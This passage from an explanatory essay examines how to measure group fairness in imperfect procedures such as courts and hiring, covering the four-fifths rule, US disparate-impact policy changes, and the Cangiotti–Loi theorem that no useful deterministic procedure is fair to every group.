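The difference shows how many people the unfairness affects. At the men's rate, 30 more of the 200 innocent women would have gone free. The ratio brings out inequalities in rare events. A court that convicted 0.4% of innocent women and 0.1% of innocent men would have the same ratio of 4, though the difference would be only 0.3 points. But ratios don't work when one rate is zero, as it was for innocent men in the second court. They also depend on which outcome one counts, while the difference is 15 points for both convictions and acquittals.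 The court that convicted innocent women four times as often as innocent men acquitted 80% of the women and 95% of the men, a ratio of 0.84, which makes the inequality look much smaller.

When there are several grades of merit, the gap between groups can be measured at each grade. If some gaps favour one group and some the other, their average can be near zero, so it is safer to report all of them, or at least the largest.

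A gap in the record may also be due to luck. Suppose the court tried only 20 innocent women and 20 innocent men, and convicted four of the women and one of the men. The rates are again 20% and 5%. There are 658,008 possible sets of five people among these 40, all equally likely if the five convictions fell at random. At least four of the five are women in 112,404 of those sets, and at least four are men in another 112,404. So a court that treated the sexes alike would produce a split at least this lopsided about 34% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test. With 200 people of each sex and the same two rates, the probability falls below one in 10,000, so luck is no longer a serious explanation.

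By a common convention, a gap is "statistically significant" if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The gap between the four women and one man is not significant by this test, but that is no evidence that the court is fair, since 40 defendants are too few to reveal even a fourfold difference in risk. With a million innocent defendants in each group, a gap between rates of 10.2% and 10.0% would be highly significant but might not matter much. Somebody who makes 40 comparisons, for example by comparing ten pairs of groups at each of four grades of merit, should expect about two to be significant by luck alone.

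### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators have long used a much cruder comparison that ignores applicants' merit. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines for hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies compare the share of applicants that an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). They generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact".

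The university above would fail the rule, because 32% is 66% of 48.5%, even though it treats equally good applicants alike. If acquittal counts as selection, the second court would pass with a ratio of exactly 1, even though every innocent person it convicts is a woman. Restricting the rule to deserving people would not fully fix it, because the court that acquits 80% of innocent women and 95% of innocent men would still pass, with a ratio of 0.84.

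The rule also handles chance poorly. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after the rule appeared, showed that it can produce large statistical errors of both kinds, finding an impact where none exists and missing real ones. Suppose a firm has ten male and ten female applicants and fills eight jobs by drawing names from a hat. It passes only if it draws four of each, so it fails 65% of the time. But a firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, although chance could hardly explain a shortfall of 900 women. The regulation allows for both problems by letting agencies disregard a large gap based on small numbers and act on a smaller one that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

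Raghavan and Kim (2026) accept that tests such as Fisher's repair some of the rule's defects, but argue that all such tests share critical limitations. They also point out that courts apply the tests afterwards, to decide whether a hiring practice needs closer scrutiny, whereas software developers now build them in beforehand as a target. The developers' use is riskier because a program can equalize selection rates as the second court did, by making more mistakes about one group.

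In court, unequal selection rates have only ever been the start of a case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, and "disparate impact" means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes such an impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

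The second step brings in something like J. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

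This is still a different question from group fairness. A test can measure what the job requires reasonably well and yet reject able women more often than able men. The second court's verdicts are likewise a good guide to guilt. The legal steps therefore identify many cases where a raw gap reflects only differences in merit, but they can also allow a test whose mistakes fall mainly on one group.

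### American enforcement since April 2025

President Trump set out to end this kind of enforcement with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump told every agency to give low priority to enforcing such rules, including Title VII's, and to review pending cases. He argued that the law creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination when outcomes differ between groups. Formally it doesn't, because the employer can defend the practice, but doing so can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the 1978 guidelines label essential in documenting just one type of study used to show that a test predicts job performance.

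On 9 June 2026 that office advised the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued mainly that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start choosing people by race. The university example shows why this is a reasonable worry about raw selection rates. To satisfy the four-fifths rule without accepting fewer private-school applicants, the university would have to accept 136 more from state schools. Unless it got better at judging merit, it would have to prefer some state-school applicants to equally good private-school applicants.

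The argument is much weaker against comparing outcomes among equally deserving people, since an employer who evened out those outcomes would be correcting its own mistakes. But the Office of Legal Counsel would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. On that reading, an employer could probably keep a test that unintentionally rejected able women twice as often as able men, unless somebody found an equally effective test with a smaller gap. Cangiotti and Loi's condition also covers unintended unfairness.

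Several agencies have acted on the policy. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Its old standard had mattered most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel black students more often than others. Raw suspension rates cannot show whether students who behaved the same way received the same punishment, but the department will now treat a disparity as discrimination only if somebody intended it. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases, according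 to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC has closed its investigations into disparate-impact claims, according to the CHRO Association's *EEOC moves to repeal longstanding safe harbor for voluntary affirmative action plans*. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Its proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines was also under White House review that month, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

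None of this changes Title VII. Congress added disparate impact to it in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain available. An employer whose test excludes one group is therefore less likely to hear from a federal agency, but rejected applicants can still sue.

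A pending Supreme Court case concerns another raw comparison, between admitted students and applicants. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a suit by parents over four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Applicants enter a lottery if they score well enough on standardised tests, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. The parents say the district designed this system to admit fewer Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian Americans were not underrepresented among admitted students compared with the applicant pool. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group in this position must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The ruling could also affect employment law, according to Law360's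 *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

The applicant pool is a poor benchmark for group fairness. In the university example, private-school pupils make up a third of the applicants and 43% of those accepted. If the university cut the acceptance rate for excellent private-school applicants from 80% to 70%, private-school pupils would still fill about 42% of the places, but the excellent ones would have a lower chance of acceptance than equally excellent applicants from state schools. Whether something similar has happened in Maryland depends on J. If the places ought to go to the students with the highest scores, students at affluent schools have a complaint. If they ought to go to those who have achieved the most with the teaching they had, the same score may reflect more merit at a poorer school, and different thresholds could make the chances of equally deserving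 students more equal.

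## Why no useful imperfect procedure is fair to every possible group

The comparisons so far have involved one trait at a time, such as a defendant's sex or an applicant's school. But every trait that doesn't make a person more or less deserving is morally arbitrary, so a court could be fair to women and still be unfair to left-handed people, or to people whose hearings fall on a Monday. Cangiotti and Loi call a procedure "absolutely" group-fair if equally deserving people have the same chances in every group that such traits could define, including groups with only one member. They prove that a deterministic procedure cannot meet this standard unless it makes no mistakes or gives everybody the same outcome.

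### The facts that settle a verdict

In a deterministic procedure, the facts in place beforehand fully determine the outcome. Cangiotti and Loi imagine a court that counts the characters in the two lawyers' written statements and convicts the defendant if the total is a prime number. The verdict is fixed as soon as the lawyers finish writing, even if the total is so large that nobody yet knows whether it is prime.

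X is 1 if the facts that settle the verdict lead to an acquittal, and 0 if they lead to a conviction. In the prime-number court, X depends on a single number. In a real trial, it would depend on the evidence, but also on the defendant's tone of voice, the temperature of the room and whether the judge was hungry. Nobody could list everything that matters, but the proof only requires that such facts exist. It assumes that a judge would always reach the same verdict if the case and all the circumstances were exactly the same.

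J is 1 for innocent defendants and 0 for guilty ones. X would always equal J in a perfect court, but when an innocent man looks guilty and the court convicts him, J is 1 and X is 0.

### The proof

Take the court that tried 10,000 people and was fair to men and women. It convicted 1,875 of the 2,500 guilty defendants and 750 of the 7,500 innocent ones. If this court is deterministic, the proof goes as follows:

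1. X settles the verdict, so the court convicts everybody with X=0 and nobody with X=1.
2. The court convicted 750 innocent people and acquitted 6,750, so some innocent people have X=0 and others have X=1.
3. X is therefore something other than innocence, which makes it a morally arbitrary trait.
4. An innocent person with X=0 is certain to be convicted, and an innocent person with X=1 is certain to go free. In symbols, P(U=0 | J=1, X=0) = 1, but P(U=0 | J=1, X=1) = 0.
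5. Group fairness requires these two probabilities to be equal, so the court is unfair to the group with X=0.

The argument works for any deterministic court that convicts some innocent people and acquits others, or convicts some guilty people and acquits others. To escape it, a court must give all the innocent the same verdict and all the guilty the same verdict. Such a court must convict exactly the guilty, convict everybody, acquit everybody, or convict exactly the innocent. The first makes no mistakes, and the other three are useless.

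The gap between the two groups is always 100 percentage points, however rarely the court makes mistakes. A court that convicts one in a million innocent people has the same gap as a court that convicts half of them. So if we measured a court's unfairness by its largest gap between any two groups, all useful but imperfect deterministic courts would count as equally unfair.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) had already made a similar point in one sentence of *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, observing that anyone could accuse an imperfect program of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They took this as a reason not to demand fairness for every group, and compared the demand to "overfitting", the statistical error of fitting a rule to chance patterns in one set of data.

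Their group is defined by the program's mistakes, whereas Cangiotti and Loi define groups by facts already in place before the verdict. If outcomes could define groups, the losers of a lottery would be a group with no chance of winning, so even a fair lottery would count as unfair. Cangiotti and Loi explicitly exclude such groups.

Counting every group also undermines their initial distinction between injustice and unfairness. They called it unjust, but not necessarily unfair, for a court to convict one innocent defendant and acquit another. But if each defendant can be a group of one, and the court is deterministic, the first defendant's risk of conviction was 100% and the second's was zero, so any such pair of verdicts is group unfairness.

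### A diagram of all procedures

Cangiotti and Loi represent every possible procedure as a point in a square. The horizontal axis shows the share of guilty defendants whom the court convicts, and the vertical axis shows the share of innocent defendants whom it convicts. Both axes run from 0% to 100%. Statisticians call this kind of diagram ROC space and usually swap the axes.

The perfect court is in the bottom right corner. A court that acquits everybody is in the bottom left corner, and one that convicts everybody is in the top right. Cangiotti and Loi call these two procedures "degenerate". A court that convicts all of the innocent and none of the guilty is in the top left corner.

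The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains the merit-blind procedures, which convict guilty and innocent people at the same rate. Courts below the diagonal are more likely to convict a guilty person than an innocent one. Half-perfect courts lie along two edges of the triangle below the diagonal. Those on the bottom edge never convict an innocent person but let some guilty people go, while those on the right edge convict all the guilty and some of the innocent. Ordinary imperfect courts are inside the triangle.

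| Procedure | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Is it fair to every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Acquits everybody | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Convicts everybody | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Merit-blind | 50%, for example | 50% | Only if it draws lots |
| Half-perfect, never convicts the innocent | 75%, for example | 0% | Not if deterministic |
| Half-perfect, always convicts the guilty | 100% | 10%, for example | Not if deterministic |
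| Ordinary imperfect | 75%, for example | 10% | Not if deterministic |

Except at the corners, a group-fair court and an unfair one can have the same position. Suppose one court tosses a coin for each defendant, and another convicts everyone born on an odd day of the month. Both convict about half of the guilty and half of the innocent, so they share a point in the middle of the diagonal. But the first gives every innocent person the same chance of conviction, while the second is as unfair as possible to innocent people born on odd days.

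We have to plot each group separately to see unfairness in the diagram. A court is fair to men and women if their two points coincide, as they did for the court with 10,000 defendants. If we divide the same defendants by X, one group's point is in the top right corner, where the court convicts everybody, and the other's is in the bottom left, where it convicts nobody, whether guilty or innocent.

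The half-perfect court that never convicts an innocent person is an awkward case for the theorem, because it is fair to all innocent people, whatever their group, and could be very useful. It fails only because it convicts some guilty people and lets others go free. It would pass for every possible group under Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity, which sets no requirement for guilty people, so the theorem depends on requiring equal treatment of guilty people. In practice, though, a court that insisted on never convicting an innocent person would probably convict hardly anybody.

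### How much chance helps

The proof does not apply to a coin toss because the facts before the toss do not determine the result. Cangiotti and Loi acknowledge that this depends on how fully we describe those facts. If the description includes everything that determines how the coin lands, the toss is deterministic too, and the people whose coins were bound to land tails have the same complaint as the people with X=0. A defender of lotteries could answer that only facts somebody could know beforehand should define a group. But nobody could know all the facts that determine the outcome of a real trial either, so this answer would also excuse some of the mistakes that ordinary courts make.

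A small amount of randomness can make a procedure fair to a few fixed groups. Suppose a court judges men more accurately than women. It convicts 80% of guilty men and 10% of innocent men, and 70% of guilty women and 20% of innocent women. The court could pick two sevenths of the men at random, ignore the verdicts in their cases and convict 45% of them by lot. It would then convict 70% of guilty men and 20% of innocent men, the same rates as for women.

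Hardt and colleagues use chance similarly, choosing at random between two cut-off scores. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, some adjustment of this kind can always equalize the error rates without making the program useless. In the example, though, the adjustment doubles the number of innocent men convicted and doesn't help any women.

Fairness to every group requires leaving far more to chance. Suppose a court convicts with probability f(e) given evidence e, where f(e) can be higher when the evidence looks worse. The evidence against a person is distinct from guilt, so it is morally arbitrary, and innocent people must have the same chance of conviction whatever the evidence against them. So f(e) must have a single value, a, for all the evidence that ever turns up against innocent people and, by the same reasoning, a single value, b, for all the evidence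 that ever turns up against guilty people.

If even one piece of evidence can turn up against both, then a and b both equal f for that evidence, so a = b. Everybody then faces the same lottery, and the court gains nothing by looking at the evidence.

A useful but imperfect procedure can be fair to every possible group only if innocent and guilty people never face the same evidence. A court could then convict a random 75% of the guilty and a random 10% of the innocent, which would be fair to every group. But it would know exactly who was guilty, so it would have no reason to make those mistakes.

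To see whether a court could be nearly fair to every group and still be useful, suppose there are 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants. The evidence is weak against 70 of the innocent, mixed against 25 and strong against 5. It is weak against 5 of the guilty, mixed against 25 and strong against 70. The table gives the average results of four lotteries.

| Chance of conviction on weak, mixed and strong evidence | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Gap in risk between innocent people with weak and strong evidence |
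|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 50%, 100% | 82.5 | 17.5 | 100 points |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 76 | 24 | 80 points |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 56.5 | 43.5 | 20 points |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 points |

As the largest gap in conviction rates between people with different evidence shrinks, the court gets proportionally worse at telling guilty people from innocent ones. With this evidence, the conviction rates of the guilty and the innocent can differ by at most 65% of that gap. If a court limited the gap to 20 points, its conviction rate for the guilty could be at most 13 points higher than its rate for the innocent.

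Moving from the first lottery to the second makes the innocent worse off as a whole. It lowers the risk of conviction from 100% to 90% for the five innocent people with strong evidence against them, so 0.5 fewer of them are convicted on average. But it raises the risk from zero to 10% for the 70 with weak evidence against them, so an average of seven more are convicted.

When there are several grades of merit, even people who never look alike can end up with the same chance of being chosen. In the university example, suppose an excellent applicant never sends in the same application as a weak one, but some excellent applicants look just like some good ones, some good ones like some fair ones, and some fair ones like some weak ones. Each grade must then have the same chance as the next, so all 3,000 applicants must have the same 37.5% chance of getting one of the 1,125 places.

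*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) found a similar chain in decisions such as lending, where a program learns from experience which kinds of applicant are the best risks. The paper required that the program never favour a worse applicant over a better one, so the program must treat two applicants alike while its estimates of their quality overlap. If A's estimate overlaps with B's, and B's overlaps with C's, the program must treat all three alike, even if it is confident that A is better than C.

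In that setting, more data eventually breaks the chain, but this can take a long time. With k kinds of applicant, a fair program may need on the order of k³ decisions before it does reasonably well, compared with k for a program that need not be fair. More cases would not help the court, because it still could not tell an innocent person from a guilty one with the same evidence against them.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) proposes a milder lottery, in which people's chances reflect how likely they are to have the most merit, given the evidence. If two job applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, the first is only a little more likely to be the better worker, so always ranking that applicant first would be unfair.

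Under the same idea, the 200 defendants above would have a 93% chance of conviction if the evidence against them was strong and a 7% chance if it was weak, because those are the shares of each group who are guilty. Two innocent people's chances of conviction could still differ by 87 points. Singh and colleagues want similar chances for people with similar evidence against them, while absolute group fairness requires equal chances for equally deserving people, however different the evidence against them.

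### Whether evidence is arbitrary

In the proof, X counts as morally arbitrary, although it may be very good evidence of innocence. In the court with 10,000 defendants, 71% of those with X=0 are guilty, compared with 8% of those with X=1.

Cangiotti and Loi's reply, that sex would be an unfair basis for verdicts even if it predicted guilt, is stronger if sex predicts guilt exactly as well as X does. Suppose that 71% of the men on trial and 8% of the women were guilty, and that there were as many men as people with X=0. A court that convicted every man and acquitted every woman would make the same number of mistakes as the real one, but would still seem much worse.

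But the theorem is troubling only if nearly every criterion other than guilt is unfair, and the example of sex does not show that. If it isn't unfair to convict people on fingerprints and testimony, then the people with X=0 are unlucky, but they may have no complaint as a group.

Philosophers have tried to explain what separates such evidence from a trait like sex. *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (Di Bello and O'Neil 2020) discusses two Hmong brothers whom Minneapolis police arrested after a package of opium arrived at their apartment. At trial, an expert testified that 95% of local opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who were only 6% of the population. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the testimony had invited jurors to weigh the brothers' ethnicity.

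Di Bello and O'Neil argue that an eyewitness, a trace at the scene or an apparent motive can mistakenly incriminate anybody, whereas a profile counts only against people who fit it. Some groups will face mistaken witnesses more often than others, but in their view this does not give those groups a higher risk of mistaken conviction, as long as jurors give the testimony its proper weight.

On this view, the timing of the comparison matters. Cangiotti and Loi compare innocent people's risks of conviction once everything that will settle the verdict is in place. At that point, a woman whom a witness has mistaken for the burglar may be certain to be convicted. Before the burglary, as far as anybody could tell, her risk may have been the same as every other innocent person's. A man who fits a criminal profile was already at higher risk then. If fairness concerns these earlier risks, a deterministic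 court can make mistakes without being unfair to anybody.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) no longer counts every group, although two of its three authors had earlier proved the theorem. It describes a burglary in which the police find footprints in US men's size 10. Only innocent people with that shoe size risk a mistaken conviction because of the prints, but Di Bello and colleagues do not think it unfair to use them. It would be unfair under the theorem's definition, because shoe size is a different trait from guilt.

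Part of their explanation is Thomson's idea that good evidence, such as the footprints, comes from the crime itself. But they don't think this can be the whole explanation, because evidence that merely predicts a crime, such as a previous conviction, often helps a court understand what happened and why. A rule against all such evidence would therefore be too strict.

*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) takes the more radical position that a profile is not evidence of guilt in a particular case. Suppose that people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up 1% of its population. By the usual calculation, learning that a suspect has such a conviction multiplies the odds of his guilt by about 80. That calculation assumes that this burglary is typical. If somebody picked a sophisticated lock in a wealthy neighbourhood in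 the middle of the day, the mix of likely burglars may be quite different. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that if we have no idea how different, we cannot tell whether the conviction counts as evidence.

If they are right, the comparison between X and sex is misleading, because fingerprints, unlike sex, are evidence about this burglary. But their argument depends on our not knowing how typical the crime is. In the imagined court where 71% of the men are guilty as charged, we know how well sex predicts guilt of the actual charges, and it still seems unfair to convict a man because he is a man. So the unfairness can't come only from sex being poor evidence.

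### What to give up

The most drastic response to the theorem is to give up group fairness and just minimise unjust outcomes. Cangiotti and Loi mention this option but do not favour it. It would mean preferring the court in the earlier example that made fewer mistakes but wrongly convicted only women. The theorem gives little support for that preference, because it rules out only fairness to all groups at once. A court can still be fair to men and women, and people who care about that can keep demanding it.

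Another response is to accept lotteries. Cangiotti and Loi resist this because innocence is a clear reason to acquit somebody, and leaving the verdict to chance is the opposite of acting on that reason. Lotteries are much easier to defend when a good is scarce. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that a chance of getting a good is the next best thing to getting it. They recommend lotteries that give people with stronger claims a better chance.

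They also worry about mistakes that repeat. Over 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of hiring software, so an able applicant whom its program underrates could be turned away almost everywhere. If each company chose partly at random, fewer people would be rejected every time. These are good reasons to use lotteries for jobs or kidneys, which are scarce, but they don't apply to criminal trials, because a court can acquit one innocent person without convicting another.

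Some funders of scientific research already draw lots among proposals near the cut-off. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) points out that a slightly higher score can still greatly increase a proposal's chance of funding in such a lottery, in one example from zero to one third. Its remedy is to let chances rise gradually with scores. This makes close calls less arbitrary but does not satisfy the theorem's standard, because two equally good proposals will still have different chances if the reviewers score them differently.

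Cangiotti and Loi prefer to narrow the groups that count, using a theory of morally arbitrary groups that does not treat every trait other than J as arbitrary. Even a few familiar traits combine into many groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. That makes 2,520 combinations, and it is unclear where a court or programmer should stop dividing people up.

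The title of Cangiotti and Loi's paper claims that group fairness is "not derivable from justice", which is more than the theorem establishes. The theorem shows that we cannot work out which groups should have equal risks just from an account of who deserves what. A theory of justice can include more than such an account, and might also explain why a society should worry when innocent women run a higher risk of conviction than innocent men, but not when innocent people with size 10 feet run a higher risk than other innocent people.

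## Which groups should count

The theorem treats innocent people with size 10 feet as a group, just as it does innocent women. Loi and colleagues would count only the women, because they hold that unequal outcomes among equally deserving people make a procedure unfair only if the outcomes vary with a trait that is morally arbitrary and also marks out a socially salient group.

They borrow the second condition from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who wrote in 2007 that a group is socially salient when being seen as a member is "important to the structure of social interactions" in many different settings. Sex meets this condition because whether people see someone as a woman affects how they treat that person at work, in a bank and on an empty street at night. Shoe size does not meet it because it affects how people treat someone in a shoe shop but hardly anywhere else.

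A salient group need not be disadvantaged. Men are as salient as women, so the salience condition also covers innocent men when a court convicts them more often than innocent women. The condition avoids the circularity that Hinsch found in lists of protected traits, because we can identify which groups shape social life without first deciding who has suffered discrimination.

### Fair equality of chances and neutral luck

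Loi and colleagues call their principle fair equality of chances. It requires that

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j) for all salient groups g and g′, at every level of desert j.

E stands for the expected value, which is the average outcome weighted by how likely each outcome is. When U can only be 0 or 1, this is the share of people who get the favourable outcome, so the formula is the earlier definition of group fairness with G limited to salient groups. Using averages extends the definition to outcomes that come in degrees. Suppose an A is worth 1 and a B is worth 0.5, and that among students of one religion whose papers deserve an A, 60% get an A and the rest get a B. Their expected outcome is 0.8, so group fairness requires that students of other religions whose papers deserve an A also average 0.8.

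Anything that affects the outcome but isn't part of J counts as luck, including a witness's poor memory or a date of birth. Luck is *neutral* when equally deserving people have the same expected outcome whichever salient group they belong to. Loi and colleagues adapted this idea from a 2009 definition of equal opportunity by Lefranc and others.

Suppose a court convicts 30% of innocent people born on odd days and 20% of those born on even days. Everyone it wrongly convicts suffers an injustice. But men and women, and Black and white people, are about equally likely to be born on an odd day, so this bad luck doesn't fall more heavily on any of those groups, and the court may still be fair. If the same gap existed between innocent Black and white defendants, the bad luck would fall more heavily on one race, and the court would be unfair.

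The trait doesn't have to cause the gap. Loi and colleagues discuss a grader who is worse at judging young students' papers, at a university where the students of one religion are younger than those of another. They consider this unfair to the younger religious group, provided the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society and not an accident of one year's intake.

This repair gets around the theorem. The people whose conviction is guaranteed by the facts of a case share no other noticeable trait, so they are not a salient group. A deterministic court that makes mistakes can therefore be fair to all salient groups.

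However, Loi and colleagues present their principle only as a necessary condition of fairness. A procedure that violates it is unfair no matter how accurate it is, but one that satisfies it may still be unfair for some other reason. We therefore cannot conclude from the principle alone that the court with the birthday gap is fair. That conclusion also requires accepting that gaps between groups nobody notices are unjust only to the individuals concerned. Loi and colleagues find this intuitively plausible but do not prove it.

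### The appeal to intuition

Their main argument for the principle is also an intuition. Suppose American courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. Loi and colleagues find this unfair, and they believe it still feels unfair when we learn that race was not the cause, as long as the real cause is firmly linked with race. They react the same way to a welfare system that helps 80% of boys in need but only 70% of girls in need.

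The birthday court has the same two conviction rates, so if the racial gap seems worse, the number of wrongful convictions can't be the reason. This is decent evidence that people care about more than the total, but weaker evidence that they care about salience as such. Anyone who hears those figures about American courts is likely to think of a long history of racist policing, and may still think of it when told to assume that race was not the cause.

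Loi and colleagues call the gap unfair "pro tanto", meaning that it counts against the courts but that other considerations might outweigh it. They acknowledge that they offer no deeper argument for the view that inequality between groups matters in itself, and they describe the step from race and sex to salient groups in general as speculation. They also support the principle by arguing that it fits well with judgements about particular cases, including cases where it helps to choose between rival statistical measures.

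A possible deeper argument is that disadvantages add up. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning, distinguishes a single prejudiced manager from an occupation closed to a group, and both from a society in which a trait such as race limits people's access to jobs, credit, housing and education at once. If one employer has a silly policy of rejecting left-handed applicants, those applicants can work elsewhere. If left-handed people met the same refusal everywhere, handedness would deserve the same concern as race. The chapter adds that race is especially serious because children usually inherit both their parents' racial group and the effects of their parents' lost opportunities.

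This explains why an innocent Black man may have more to complain about than an innocent man born on the 3rd of the month. But it makes a court's unfairness depend partly on what banks and landlords do. It also fits disadvantaged groups better than salient ones, since white men are a salient group whose disadvantages don't usually accumulate in this way.

Some philosophers reject the premise that group inequality matters in itself, or at least deny that anyone may impose that premise on others. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased usually means demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. According to the paper, people may make moral demands in public settings, such as lawmaking or activism, only if nobody could reasonably reject them. It argues that the usual accounts of bias fail this test because they rest on egalitarian theories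 of justice that reasonable people disagree about.

The paper's main example is a bank that lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, though the difference disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Fair equality of chances is less demanding here than the views the paper addresses. It does not imply that the bank acts wrongly merely by adding to racial inequality in wealth, as long as applicants who would repay had the same chance of a loan in both groups. Still, someone could agree that courts owe every innocent person an acquittal but deny that they also owe anyone an even spread of mistakes, and the example of the 30% and 20% conviction rates gives that person no reason to change their mind.

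### How departures from justice are spread

Theories of distributive justice mostly concern what each individual should have, yet computer scientists test fairness by comparing averages for groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) address this puzzle in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* They argue that no real procedure gives every individual what a theory of justice requires, and that group fairness concerns how the departures from the just distribution are spread across groups.

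They therefore propose two checks. The first is how close individuals come to getting what they should. If some people don't get exactly that, the second is to check whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

A procedure can do well on either check and badly on the other. Imagine a hundred students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives 95 of them a B and five a C, which is nearly right, but the five are the only members of a group the teacher dislikes. Or imagine a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin. Many people get the wrong decision, but no group does worse than another.

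What counts as a departure depends on the theory of justice. Suppose everybody needs one pill to recover. In one group of ten patients, everyone gets one pill. In another group of ten, five patients get two pills and five get none. Both groups average one pill per person, but everyone in the first group recovers and only half of the second group does. Hertweck and colleagues would compare the share of each group that gets enough pills. Fair equality of chances gives the same answer only if U measures recovery rather than pills.

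If justice means making the worst-off people as well off as possible, the comparison changes again. Hertweck and colleagues describe six equally talented people who earn between €10 and €60 an hour:

| | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First distribution** | Anna | Berta | Anton | Basti | Adriana | Barbara |
| **Second distribution** | Berta | Basti | Barbara | Anna | Anton | Adriana |

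The worst-off person earns €10 in both distributions. But the people whose names begin with B belong to a marginalised group, and in the second distribution they hold the three lowest-paid jobs. Hertweck and colleagues think anyone who cares about both the worst off and fairness to groups should prefer the first. For larger populations, they suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%.

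This account explains why group comparisons supplement a theory of justice for individuals instead of replacing it, but not which groups to compare. Departures from justice can also affect people born on odd days more than people born on even days, and Hertweck and colleagues simply assume that the relevant groups are social ones.

The departures also don't have to be equal. Loi and colleagues mention an alternative that would make the worst-treated group, among equally deserving people, as well off as possible. Under this version, the court that convicted 10% of innocent defendants of both sexes is still better than the one that convicted no innocent men and 17.9% of innocent women. But the second court has no reason to convict innocent men just to make the rates equal.

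### When sex and race each pass

The first of those courts had 7,500 innocent defendants and convicted 10% of the women and 10% of the men. Suppose the defendants were also Black or white, in the following numbers.

| Innocent defendants convicted | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) |
| **White** | 250 of 3,000 (8.3%) | 350 of 3,000 (11.7%) | 600 of 6,000 (10%) |
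| **Both races** | 350 of 3,500 (10%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 750 of 7,500 (10%) |

The court convicts innocent women at the same rate as innocent men, and innocent Black people at the same rate as innocent white people, so it passes both tests. But an innocent Black woman is four times as likely to be convicted as an innocent Black man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it. In their more extreme example, a program accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else, so it accepts half of each sex and half of each race.

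When two traits with two values each both pass the test exactly, any extra mistakes always fall on two groups that differ in both traits. Here, if everyone had faced a 10% error rate, 50 fewer innocent Black women and 50 fewer innocent white men would have been convicted. Those 50 people are a much larger share of the smaller group, about a tenth of the innocent Black women compared with less than 2% of the innocent white men.

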